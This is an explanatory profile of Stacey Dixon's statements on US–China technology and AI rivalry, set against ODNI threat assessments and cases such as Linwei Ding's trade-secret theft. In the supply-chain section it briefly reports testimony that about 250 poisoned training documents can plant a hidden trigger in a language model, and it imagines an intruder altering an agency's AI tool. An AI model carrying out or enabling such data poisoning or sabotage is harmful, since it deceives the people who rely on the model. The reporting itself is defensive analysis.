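# Stacey Dixon on US–China competition in artificial intelligence and technology

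## Stacey Dixon's office and the record of her public statements

Stacey Dixon is an American mechanical engineer who served as Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, the second-ranking post in the US intelligence community, from August 2021 to January 2025. She had previously worked on spy satellites, helped Congress set intelligence budgets and directed the agency that funds high-risk research for the intelligence services. During her tenure, the United States and China increasingly competed over advanced technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). She brought a knowledge of engineering and experience in deciding how money was spent to her remarks on that rivalry and on protecting American laboratories and suppliers from foreign spies. She seldom discussed the rivalry, and nearly all her public statements were on behalf of her office.

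### The principal deputy's job

The intelligence community consists of 18 US government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. Some, like the CIA, stand alone, while most sit inside larger departments such as Defense. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a national commission called for these organisations to work together more closely, and in 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to achieve this. The director sets priorities for what the agencies collect and analyse, draws up their joint budget and oversees relations with foreign intelligence services. The director does not run the agencies from day to day, so influence over the budget matters a good deal. Dixon wrote in 2021, in her answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Dr. Stacey Dixon*, that most federal oversight offices have direct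 lines of authority inside one department, whereas ODNI has to work across 18 organisations that each have their own management.

By law, the principal deputy assists the director and acts in the director's place during an absence or disability. The rest of the job depends largely on what the director wants. Dixon wrote that Avril Haines, the director at the time, wanted her to concentrate on the intelligence community's budget and resources, policies, capabilities, collection and technology, and to do some work on staffing and diversity. ODNI's deputy directors and the heads of its centres would report to her. She would also lead the Deputies Committee, which she already attended for her own agency and where the agencies' second-ranking officials work out how to allocate resources. She later chaired a Commercial Strategy Board, set up in 2023, which uses unclassified documents to tell companies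 what data the intelligence and defence agencies hope to buy, as Dixon (2024) explained in *PDDNI Dixon As-Delivered Remarks at GEOINT 2024 Symposium*.

Dixon gave the 2021 answers before she held the job they describe. Outsiders cannot check whether she later favoured AI over, say, satellites when money was short, because the detailed intelligence budget is classified.

Dixon told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2024 that her work was apolitical, and that she did not set policy but did the intelligence work that informs the people who do, according to *Inspired to Serve* (Marcellus, 2024). It would therefore be odd for her to argue for or against a particular tariff or export control, and her silence on such measures tells us little. Her account of ODNI fits her years there better than it fits the present. In October 2026 the White House gave its AI portfolio to the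 current director, Jay Clayton, who now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The office has also become smaller since an acting director, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 staff within days in June, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### From coronary arteries to satellites

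Dixon earned her doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2000 with a dissertation on the mechanics of coronary arteries. She did not set out to become an intelligence officer. She told senators at her confirmation that her postdoctoral fellowship had ended during a recession and that she most needed a job (Dixon, in *Statement for the Record*). In her CV, Dixon dates her first intelligence post from 2003, when she joined the CIA's science and technology directorate to work at the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites. She headed a science division there and was the lead scientist on a new satellite capability until 2007.

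She then joined the staff of the House intelligence committee, where she oversaw the science and technology work of the CIA and ODNI, and in October 2008 she became the committee's budget director. Her team wrote the classified annex to the yearly intelligence bill for fiscal years 2010 and 2011. Congress uses the annex to direct how the agencies spend their money, which was about $80 billion a year at the time.

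After about five years at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyses imagery, Dixon moved in January 2016 to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays universities and companies for research too risky for the intelligence agencies to count on. She was its deputy director until September 2018 and its director until July 2019, and she lists quantum technology, biometrics, forecasting and language translation among its programmes in those years. She then returned to NGA as deputy director and stayed until she joined ODNI. She took the oath on 4 August 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which prepares briefings for members of Congress.

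When Haines left office on 20 January 2025, Dixon became acting director. President Trump replaced her five days later with Lora Shiao, another ODNI official. Dixon now teaches at Georgia Tech's Sam Nunn School of International Affairs. She is also a principal at WestExec Advisors and a senior adviser at Teneo, both consultancies, and she advises Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and AI companies. In September 2026 she joined the board of trustees of Riverside Research, a nonprofit research organisation, as Smith (2026) reported in *Dixon, Deptula Join Riverside Research Board of Trustees*. Her ties to firms with a stake in technology are relevant when weighing her future statements about it.

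### The Annual Threat Assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI's yearly unclassified report to Congress on threats to the United States, is the natural document to compare with Dixon's statements. Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires it, as ExecutiveGov noted in *ODNI Unveils 2022 Annual Threat Assessment Report* (2022). The director releases it in coordination with the agency heads, and it goes to the intelligence and armed services committees. ODNI (2022) described that year's edition as the intelligence community's "collective insights" into the most direct and serious threats of the following year.

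The Annual Threat Assessment has no individual author. ODNI issues it on behalf of the whole intelligence community, and the director answers for it in public. When Haines (2022) presented it to the House in *2022 ATA DNI Opening Statement as Delivered to the HPSCI*, she spoke for the community with colleagues beside her. Her successor, Tulsi Gabbard, did the same in March 2026, accompanied by the directors of the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Dixon's CV lists no open hearing on the assessment. She was second in command at ODNI when it published several editions, but nothing public shows what part she played in drafting them, so their statements cannot be attributed to her personally.

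Dixon's own stated views and the office's assessments meet in one place, her answers to the senators' questionnaire of 2021. Asked what she viewed as the principal threats to national security, and on what basis, she replied that the 2021 assessment captured the situation effectively, named China as the principal threat from any state, and quoted the assessment in support. This was her clearest endorsement of an assessment, but she was still at NGA then, and that edition came out before she joined the office.

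### The statements in date order

Dixon lists three open congressional hearings in her CV. One was for her confirmation and two were about personnel vetting, the process of deciding whom the government can trust with secrets. None was about China or AI. With the speeches and interviews added, the traceable record looks like this:

- 6 September 2018: a lecture on policy and high-risk research, days into her time as IARPA director. A university news item, Georgia Tech's *IARPA Director Stacey Dixon Gives Talk on Technology Policy and National Intelligence*, gives an outline.
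- Summer 2021: her written answers to 56 questions from the Senate Intelligence Committee.
- 20 July 2021: the confirmation hearing, which she shared with two other nominees. The printed record is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2022).
- 14 March 2022: a panel on disinformation at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, which Moody (2022) described in *PDDNI Connects with New Audiences at SXSW*.
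- 26 April 2022: a 20-minute keynote in Colorado at GEOINT, the yearly conference of the satellite imagery and mapping trade. Trajectory Magazine's *Integrating the INTs* is a report of it.
- 15 November 2022: a keynote at the GeoSpectrum conference, of which ODNI's *News Articles 2022* has a one-sentence notice.
- 29 March 2023: Senate testimony on personnel vetting.
- Second half of 2023: a keynote at the Intel Summit in Virginia on competition with China and Russia and on data. The source is a trade-press report, GovCon Wire's *Strategic Competition & Data Take Center Stage*.
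- 5 March 2024: an interview about her first weeks in office, GovExec's *Episode 1* (2024).
- 24 April 2024: a speech on supply chains to government security specialists and their contractors (Dixon (2024), in *PDDNI Dixon Remarks at NCSC's Annual Supply Chain Technical Exchange Conference*).
- 6 May 2024: a second GEOINT keynote, mostly about space.
- 10 July 2024: further Senate testimony on personnel vetting.
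- 25 September 2024: the conversation at Carnegie Mellon.
- 3 February 2026: a half-hour keynote at a symposium on the future of intelligence, for which the schedule survives in Georgia Tech's *The Age of Ubiquitous Information and the Future of Intelligence* (2026). No text of the talk appears to be public.

This record is surely incomplete. Dixon's CV also lists a cybersecurity summit in 2020, a podcast in March 2021 and talks at ten universities. Her office published little of what she said. ODNI's archived *Speeches & Interviews 2024* page has five entries, two by Dixon and three by Haines. The 2023 page also has five entries, but none are by Dixon, although she gave the Intel Summit keynote that year.

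### Telling Dixon's views from her office's

Dixon's written answers are the fullest of these texts, and she had time to weigh every sentence in them, but she did not choose the subjects. The questionnaire is a standard form, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Aaron Lukas* (2025), prepared for her successor, opens with the same question. China comes up because senators asked about threats. Dixon did not mention China in her opening statement, where she chose the topics, but it would be a mistake to read much into that, since the statement is two pages long and mostly about her career.

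Dixon also relied on Haines throughout the questionnaire. On relations with the CIA and on surveillance law, she restated positions Haines had already given the committee, and when senators asked whether ODNI had enough staff, she said she supported the president's budget request. The answers in which she cites her own experience are more informative. She wrote that after 18 years in the intelligence community, she had found its greatest management problem was recruiting and keeping skilled people. She also offered her own mild criticism that the community had been "late to modernize" in this area.

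Dixon's prepared speeches are good evidence of what ODNI wanted its audiences to hear. ODNI published the April 2024 speech "as prepared for delivery", so she may have departed from the text, whereas the May GEOINT text records her remarks as delivered. In both speeches, given twelve days apart to different audiences, she urged that "know your supplier" become as common a phrase as "know your customer". Such repetition usually means that an office has settled on a message, whether or not the speaker cares about it personally.

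The quotations in GovCon Wire's trade-press report on the 2023 keynote contain stumbles that a speechwriter would have removed, so they are probably closer to how Dixon speaks unscripted. But a reporter chose them, and without a transcript readers can't check what came before or after. GovCon Wire also shares an owner with the club that hosted the event, which makes awkward questions less likely.

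We can learn little from this record about what Dixon privately thought. Her speeches would probably have read much the same even if she had believed that her colleagues were exaggerating China's progress in technology, or badly underrating it. The principal deputy "reinforces the DNI's priorities", as she put it in 2021, and has to represent analysts' work faithfully to decision-makers. By that standard, an official who replaced the intelligence community's judgment with her own hunches in a speech would be doing the job badly. Dixon also knew things she could not say publicly. If she left a Chinese programme out of a speech, she may have thought it unimportant, or it may have been too sensitive to mention.

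Her remarks are some evidence of her own views. She accepted the post and kept it for three and a half years, and it is hard to imagine her doing so if she rejected the main points she was making. This suggests that she broadly agreed with the community's position, but not much more.

Dixon might speak more freely now that she has left government, though former intelligence officers must still submit what they write about their work for review before publication. There is very little evidence so far of whether she does. Apart from the Georgia Tech keynote, her main public statement since January 2025 is a two-sentence quotation in an undated press release from Paladin Capital Group, in which she calls for cooperation across sectors against "emerging and disruptive trends". She used almost the same phrase in her opening statement to the Senate in 2021.

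## China as a competitor in technology

American officials call China a threat, a competitor and an adversary, sometimes all in one hearing. A threat can do harm and may intend to, like Chinese hackers inside an American pipeline operator's network. A competitor wants something the United States also wants, such as the lead in an industry, and can win it without harming anyone, for example when a Chinese company sells a better battery. An adversary is hostile, so cooperating with it looks suspect even where both sides would gain. "Adversary" also has legal consequences, because Commerce Department rules on technology suppliers have listed China as a "foreign adversary" since 2021.

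In the spring of 2021, the heads of the intelligence agencies described China both as a competitor and in more adversarial terms. Haines told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 14 April that China was increasingly "a near-peer competitor" and "an unparalleled priority" for the intelligence community. At the same hearing, William Burns, then CIA director, said competition in technology was at the core of the rivalry with "an increasingly adversarial Chinese Communist Party". Two weeks later, Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called China both a "major security challenge" and a "long-term strategic competitor". Erickson (2021), in *Office of the Director of National Intelligence “2021 Annual Threat Assessment”*, reprinted Berrier's testimony alongside the assessment's passages on China.

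Dixon used fewer of these words, and used them less often:

| Occasion | Her words | Whom they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers, summer 2021 | "principal nation-state threat" | China |
| Written answers, summer 2021 | "global competitors" | No country named |
| Confirmation hearing, 20 July 2021 | "strategic competitors" | Rivals in space, after a question about China and Russia |
| Intel Summit keynote, September 2023 | "intensifying strategic competition" | China and Russia |

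She did not call China an adversary in any of these passages.

### Her 2021 answer on principal threats

In her written answer on principal threats, Dixon told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the threat from China was "specifically the plans and intentions of the Chinese Communist Party".

The reference to the party was conventional by then. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, had said in April that America's problem was with the Chinese Communist Party, not with the Chinese people or Asian-Americans. Matthew Olsen, a Justice Department nominee who appeared beside Dixon in July, made the same distinction and cited the rise in anti-Asian violence as a reason to be careful. Intelligence officers also commonly use the phrase "plans and intentions", which they contrast with capabilities. For example, analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but can't tell from those images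 what China's leaders intend to do with the missiles.

The sentence Dixon quoted from the 2021 threat assessment described Beijing as combining its military power with its "economic, technological, and diplomatic clout" to preserve the party, secure what it sees as its territory and "pursue international cooperation at Washington's expense". The word "technological" is its only reference to technology. In the part of the answer that Dixon wrote herself, she said China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were investing in military forces, nuclear weapons, space and cyber operations, but she didn't mention AI.

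Dixon did not quote two of the assessment's more pointed lines about China and technology. In the same chapter, ODNI (2021) called China "the top threat to US technological competitiveness". In a later section on emerging technology, it called China "the primary strategic competitor" because China had a "well-resourced and comprehensive strategy" for acquiring and using technology. The question was about threats of every kind and her answer was three short paragraphs, so the omission is weak evidence about how much she worried about Chinese technology.

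Dixon went a little further than the assessment she was endorsing, though, by ranking China first among states as a threat to national security as a whole. The assessment's passages on China used "top threat" only for technological competitiveness and described the country generally as a "near-peer competitor". Haines's "unparalleled priority" comes close to Dixon's ranking, but a priority is a decision about where to direct effort, and an agency might prioritize a country merely because it is hard to understand. Much of the difference is probably due to the senators' wording, since they asked for threats.

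In another written answer, about intelligence units in departments other than Defense, Dixon wrote that "the rise of global competitors" pointed to subjects that those departments handle, and that money and people might need to shift to them. She said this was her own observation from her time at NGA and on the Deputies Committee. She did not name the competitors or the departments, but Treasury and Energy both have such units, and a rivalry over industry and research would give them more work.

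### What she told the senators in person

At the hearing, Senator Michael Bennet called space critical to competition with China. He quoted the 2021 assessment's judgment that Beijing was working to match or exceed American capabilities there, mentioned a Russian anti-satellite test, and asked whether the government was buying new technology fast enough. Dixon spent most of her reply on buying from commercial satellite companies more quickly. She did not name China, but said that "we do have strategic competitors" who were trying to be better than the United States in space, and that her colleagues at NGA felt this "very acutely" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2022). She added that the country had to keep its superiority in both the underlying science and what it had in orbit.

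Senator Roy Blunt asked Dixon more directly about AI. He wanted to know how she would coordinate the intelligence community's investments in AI, machine learning, quantum computing and cyber. She said agencies should show one another what they are developing and agree on a shared plan, but she did not mention foreign rivals.

In her prepared statement, Dixon had similarly told the committee that the agencies should harness technological change "from wherever it originates" and position the nation "to be competitive against" emerging disruptive trends. As worded, the United States is competing against the trends themselves rather than another country. This may just be loose drafting, but she returned to the idea of technology as a problem in its own right two years later.

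### The 2023 keynote

Dixon gave her fullest recorded account of the rivalry in a speech at the Intel Summit in McLean, Virginia. GovConWire's *POC's 9th Annual Intel Summit Features Headlining Speakers* (2023) announced the event for Thursday, 21 September 2023, and the later report of her speech also gives the day as Thursday.

She told the audience that two sets of challenges "define the strategic landscape". One was "the intensifying strategic competition with China and Russia". She said great powers, regional powers and non-state groups were vying for influence and challenging the international order and its rules. According to GovCon Wire, she described this competition as touching almost everything, across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and as extending to "economic and business relationships" and even to dealings between individuals. The other set was problems that cross borders: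 climate change, migration, health security and emerging technologies.

Dixon grouped technology with the problems that no country faces alone. The list is the reporter's paraphrase and quotes only a few of her words, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but her office drew the same distinction in the National Intelligence Strategy. The strategy, which Haines had issued that August to set goals for all 18 intelligence organisations, describes strategic competition among the United States, China and Russia separately from shared global challenges, which include climate, health and disruptive technology. Its first goal is to position the intelligence community for "intensifying strategic competition", the phrase Dixon used, and another goal covers transnational problems.

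The 2023 threat assessment, which the Senate Intelligence Committee considered at its hearing on 8 March 2023, had opened much like Dixon's keynote. It described great powers, rising regional powers and non-state actors vying for dominance in the global order, then turned to shared challenges, including fast-changing technologies that might help or harm. Dixon's sentence on this competition closely follows the assessment's, but she spoke of "influence" instead of "dominance". She therefore gave the office's established account in slightly milder words.

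The division matters in practice because the same technology can be both a rival's asset and a shared hazard. If Chinese engineers built an AI system that planned military operations better than American staff officers can, the United States would naturally respond as a competitor, by learning about the system, building a better one and slowing China down. If widely available AI let small criminal groups attack hospitals or design a pathogen, Chinese cities would be in danger too. An American lead would not remove that danger, and some of the useful responses would need Beijing's help. The two kinds of response can interfere with each other. Restricting chip sales makes joint work on safety harder to arrange, and sharing safety methods may give China something useful. The administration Dixon served tried to do both. Its officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss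 the risks of AI, while it was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

In the surviving quotations, Dixon did not say how to weigh one against the other, which was a matter of policy. Her quoted remarks on AI that day were about her own agencies' use of it, not China's. She had other chances to say more, including a keynote that Georgetown University's *Kalaris Intelligence Conference 2023* (2023) lists immediately before a panel on how the United States can promote innovation and protect critical technology.

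### The threat assessments from 2021 to 2024

The assessments give technology, and later AI, a growing place in their account of China. ODNI published the 2021 edition on 13 April 2021. ODNI's release notice, *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021), listed "great power competition" and "rapidly evolving technology" as separate parts of the background. The assessment covered AI in its section on emerging technology, alongside sections on cyber, illegal drugs and migration, and did not mention it in the chapter on China. The emerging technology section was still largely about China. In it, ODNI named biotechnology, advanced computing and AI as broad technologies that Beijing saw as critical to its military and economic future.

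Haines was more specific when she presented that edition, telling senators that China was "increasingly catching up to us" across a series of technology sectors. She listed AI, microelectronics, biotechnology and quantum computing among the areas of competition that needed attention. She also said that China's economic, environmental and demographic weaknesses could complicate its rise. In her answer three months later, Dixon did not give this list or mention these weaknesses.

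ODNI released the 2022 edition on 8 March 2022, the first after Dixon took office. Erickson (2022), in *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reprinted its China chapter, which again identified China as the top threat to American technological competitiveness. The office added subsidies and trade policy to espionage as ways Beijing favoured its own companies, and warned that these advanced its ability to lead the world in technology and in setting technical standards. Standards are the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, and a country whose companies write them gains a commercial advantage. The office also warned that Chinese control of Taiwan would probably disrupt the world's supply of semiconductor chips. AI was again absent from the chapter.

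In 2023 ODNI paid more attention to chips. It expected China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity to rise from 11 percent in 2019 to 18 percent by 2025, mostly in older types of chips. That would be a gain for China in a large market, but it is little indication of China's position in the advanced chips companies use to train AI models.

In the 2024 edition, ODNI described "an ambitious but anxious China" amid "accelerating strategic competition among major powers", as quoted in Counterpoint's *US Intelligence Report Warns Of ‘Strategic Competition, Of Ambitious China’*. The China chapter now included AI. ODNI wrote that Beijing wanted to become a science and technology superpower and was prioritizing AI, biotechnology, quantum information science, semiconductors and energy. It also reported that Chinese influence operators were experimenting with generative AI.

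The intelligence community changed the sentence Dixon had quoted in 2021 over these years. In 2021, it wrote that China was using its "clout" to "preserve the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). In 2022, it wrote that China aimed to "strengthen CCP rule" and "pursue global influence". By 2024, it was writing of China's "diplomatic and technological dominance" and its pursuit of "global power", as quoted by the Taipei Times (2024). Someone who read only this sentence each year would conclude that China had overtaken the United States.

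In the 2024 passage on chips, ODNI judged that Chinese firms would struggle to make the most advanced chips well and in volume without the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A country in that position does not dominate technology in general, and I trust this narrower judgment over the summary sentence. Wording can also change without new intelligence. Many offices edit an unclassified report, and AI had become far more prominent after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

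Dixon's statements overlap with these editions mainly on the broad claim that China is the leading state rival and that the rivalry extends well beyond the military. She ranked China first among threats more firmly than the 2021 text did. Her answer on principal threats and the published quotations from her keynote do not mention Chinese chips, technical standards or Beijing's priorities in AI.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

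ODNI published its next assessment in March 2025, after Dixon had left government, and its language on AI was much more definite. Dawn reported that the office wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy "designed to displace the United States" as the most influential AI power by 2030. The office also expected the Chinese military to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce fake news and imitate people online. Gabbard told senators that China was "our most capable strategic competitor". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the report biased and said "we have no intention of surpassing anyone or replacing anyone", according to Space War.

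In the 2026 edition, ODNI called China the most capable competitor in AI. This ranks China against other rivals, and China could be well behind the United States or nearly level with it. The 2025 claim is bolder because it attributes a goal and a date to Beijing. Neither claim can be used to interpret what Dixon said in 2021 or 2023.

### What China wants from AI

Some analysts think Washington has misunderstood China's goal. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, argued in April 2026 that Chinese policy aims to spread AI through the economy rather than to win a race to general AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. On this view, Beijing cares most about improving factories, hospitals and public services, so it values a slightly weaker model in wide use more than a stronger one in a laboratory.

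Chan seems to be right about what official Chinese policy emphasises. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, with AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Companies may have different aims from the state. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a step towards systems far more capable than people.

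His argument weakens the threat assessments less than it first appears to. A country could become the most influential AI power without building general AI, by selling useful systems to half the world and writing the technical standards for them. The 2021 edition described a strategy to acquire and "use" technology for national goals, which fits the spread of AI through factories quite well. His argument is a stronger objection to reading "displace the United States" as meaning that Beijing is racing towards a single goal.

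Chan's argument barely applies to Dixon's statements. She did not say in the 2021 answer or the quoted parts of the keynote that China was racing towards general AI, or that the first country to build it would win. Her 2023 description of competition included economic and business relationships, where the spread of AI would matter a good deal. Although she didn't make this argument herself, her 2021 suggestion about moving resources to intelligence units outside Defense would suit a rival of the kind Chan describes, since intelligence agencies would have to follow Chinese factories and exports as well as laboratories.

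The dispute bears on one part of Dixon's record, because she located the threat from China in the party's "plans and intentions", and Chan and the more alarmed readers of the assessments disagree about what the party intends for AI. If Beijing's main purpose is economic growth, the technology looks more like a competitor's asset and less like a threat, though a richer and more productive China could also afford stronger armed forces. Chan's case rests on what Chinese officials publish and fund. The intelligence agencies may have secret reporting on what those officials say in private, but the unclassified assessments include little of the evidence behind their conclusions, so outsiders cannot check whether that evidence contradicts Chan's case.

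## Protecting American research and supply chains

Dixon made her fullest public statement on China and technology in a speech about suppliers on 24 April 2024, at the annual supply chain conference of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) in Springfield, Virginia. The NCSC is the part of ODNI that coordinates defence against foreign spying. The conference deals with supply chain risk management, which means finding and reducing the ways an adversary could use a supplier to steal from, spy on or sabotage the supplier's customers.

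Dixon argued that American intelligence depends on a few advanced technologies, and that China plans to lead in the same ones and will use any means to do so. She said that if China gets inside American systems, their advantages can become disadvantages, so the United States could "run faster" and still fall behind. Her claim about China's plans is easy to check and holds up well, but her conclusion about falling behind depends on an assumption she did not state.

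### The fields China plans to lead

Dixon's list covered quantum sensing and computing, cryptology, AI, microelectronics, genetics and biotechnology, and technologies for use in space, in the air, on land and at sea. She said China's plans name these fields as top priorities. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 does single out AI, quantum information, integrated circuits, and genetics and biotechnology. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which would mean overtaking the United States, though the goal does not mention it by name.

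Chinese planners would probably have chosen most of these fields even if American spies had no use for them. Japan and the European Union prioritize many of the same ones. We can infer from the overlap where the United States and China will compete, but not whether China will compete fairly.

### Espionage, theft and ordinary business

Dixon named espionage, theft and "seemingly legitimate corporate or academic relationships" as China's methods. She also cited Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, who had accused China of wholesale theft of American innovation.

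The usual figures for this theft are rough. At an August 2021 hearing, published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence as *Beijing's Long Arm* (2023), Mark Warner cited an FBI estimate that China steals $300 billion to $600 billion of American intellectual property a year, a range too wide to reflect close measurement. Warner also said that 80 percent of the Justice Department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure counts allegations, which prosecutors can't always prove.

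The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, shows the difference. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, the month before Dixon's speech, though she did not mention him. According to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, they said he joined Google in 2019 and began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. He took thousands of pages about the chips, hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that he wanted the documents to build a startup in China. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found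 Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give secrets to officials. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's ruling that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

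The trade secret convictions stand. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) put the number of sanctioned Chinese entities at five in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

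The case supports Dixon's claim that people steal American AI secrets for use in China, but it is poor evidence that Beijing directs them. The distinction matters for prevention because the two kinds of thief can be detected in different ways. Google could watch for bulk copying of files to catch either an engineer who wants to get rich or one who answers to an intelligence officer, but only the second would leave evidence in China for American spies to find.

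Business and academic ties are harder to judge than theft. A Chinese company might fund a laboratory at an American university, buy a small stake in a startup or hire an engineer away from a rival. Each of these can be lawful and may benefit the American side, but each can also transfer know-how to China. Dixon's use of "seemingly" implies a hidden purpose, but she did not explain how a university or company could recognize one.

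### Running faster and falling behind

Dixon's claim that advantages "turn into disadvantages" once an adversary gets inside is plausible for systems already in use. Suppose an intelligence agency relies on an AI tool to find missile launchers in satellite images. An intruder who can read the agency's queries learns where it is looking, and one who can alter the tool could make it miss a certain kind of launcher. The agency might then be worse off than without the tool, because its analysts would have stopped checking the images themselves.

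AI may be unusually vulnerable to such sabotage. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, told a House committee that researchers had found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that larger models did not need more (Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*).

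By contrast, if a Chinese company steals the design of a Google chip, Google still has the design and the engineers who made it. The theft shrinks Google's lead, perhaps to nothing, but Google falls behind only if the Chinese company then improves on the design faster than Google does. Dixon's warning that a faster runner could still fall behind therefore applies to sabotage and to spying on systems in use, but much less to stolen research, a distinction she did not make.

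### The breach figures

To show that the danger was growing, Dixon said that the United States had a record number of data breaches in 2023, 72 percent more than in 2021, the previous record year. She added that cyberattacks had enabled "every single one".

The first part is right. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2023 Annual Data Breach Report* (2024) counted 3,205 compromises of personal data in 2023, up from 1,860 in 2021. The centre, a nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, later revised the 2023 figure to 3,202 and counted 3,158 for 2024 (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2025). But "every single one" is wrong if this report was her source, as the matching percentage suggests. The centre attributed 2,365 of the compromises, about 74 percent, to cyberattacks, 729 to system and human errors, such as exposing data in emails, and 53 to physical causes, such as stolen devices.

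The figures also cover personal information taken or exposed by anyone, rather than Chinese theft of technology, and much of the stealing is by criminals who want to commit fraud. More than 1,400 of the public notices did not say how the attack happened, so nobody could work out China's share from them. The same report's figures on attacks against suppliers suited her subject better. The Identity Theft Resource Center traced 242 compromises to such attacks, which affected 2,769 organisations, or about eleven per compromise.

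She also named three intrusions. Chinese hackers are widely blamed for stealing millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, and for the 2023 break-in known as Storm-0558, which reached government email accounts through Microsoft. In the third, SolarWinds, hackers hid malicious code in a routine update to network software that thousands of customers then installed. The US government attributed SolarWinds, the clearest example of a supply chain attack among the three, to Russia.

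### Knowing one's suppliers

Dixon urged companies to examine their suppliers more closely and to bring acquisition, cyber and enterprise security into one programme. NCSC had organised its 2024 campaign around these three areas, under the initials A.C.E. NCSC (2024) gave an example of a problem in each: a contractor that fails to deliver on time, a breach that threatens the integrity of data, and an insider who compromises company or customer information.

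She also announced new ODNI guidance that builds on a risk assessment process from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. In NIST's general method, an organisation lists its threats and weaknesses, estimates how likely and how bad each kind of harm would be, and decides how much risk it will accept. For example, a buyer should accept less risk in a satellite's guidance computer than in an office printer.

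An agency might buy a server to run AI on satellite images. The main contractor orders the server from a manufacturer, which buys chips designed in California, made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia. A small subcontractor writes the software that controls the server's cooling and power, and to save time it uses a free code library that a volunteer maintains. The agency may have a contract with only the main contractor.

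Acquisition security would mean requiring the contractor by contract to name its subcontractors and report any change of ownership. The contractor could also check the subcontractors against government lists. ODNI's *Risks From Foreign Adversarial Exposure* (2024) refers companies to several, including section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which bars federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. For cybersecurity, the subcontractor would digitally sign its code so that the server rejects altered versions, and would supply a software bill of materials, which lists everything in the program. ODNI and two other agencies covered these bills of materials in a guide for software buyers, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI, ODNI release recommended practice guide for software customers*. Enterprise security would include limiting which employees can use the signing key.

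All this could still miss an attack through the volunteer's library. Less than four weeks before Dixon spoke, a Microsoft engineer investigating logins that took half a second too long found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust before planting it. A bill of materials would have listed the program and its version number but given no sign of the backdoor.

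Dixon wanted the checks to extend from main contractors to their subcontractors "to the nth degree". She acknowledged that companies have to think about cost, schedule and performance, and said the government must give them better incentives to look for risk. But she did not say whether these incentives would be higher payments, stricter contracts or penalties. This is a large gap, because the small subcontractor in the example has the least money for security and may regard its list of suppliers as a trade secret.

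### Warning companies and universities

NCSC had been taking a similar message to industry since early in Dixon's tenure. In October 2021 it narrowed its work on protecting technology to five fields: AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, semiconductors and autonomous systems. It began a campaign to warn companies and researchers that China and Russia were pursuing these fields by legal and illegal means (Axios, 2021). It wrote in an accompanying paper that the outcome could decide whether the United States stays the leading superpower or "is eclipsed by strategic competitors". Dixon's 2024 list includes four of the five fields but does not list autonomous systems separately.

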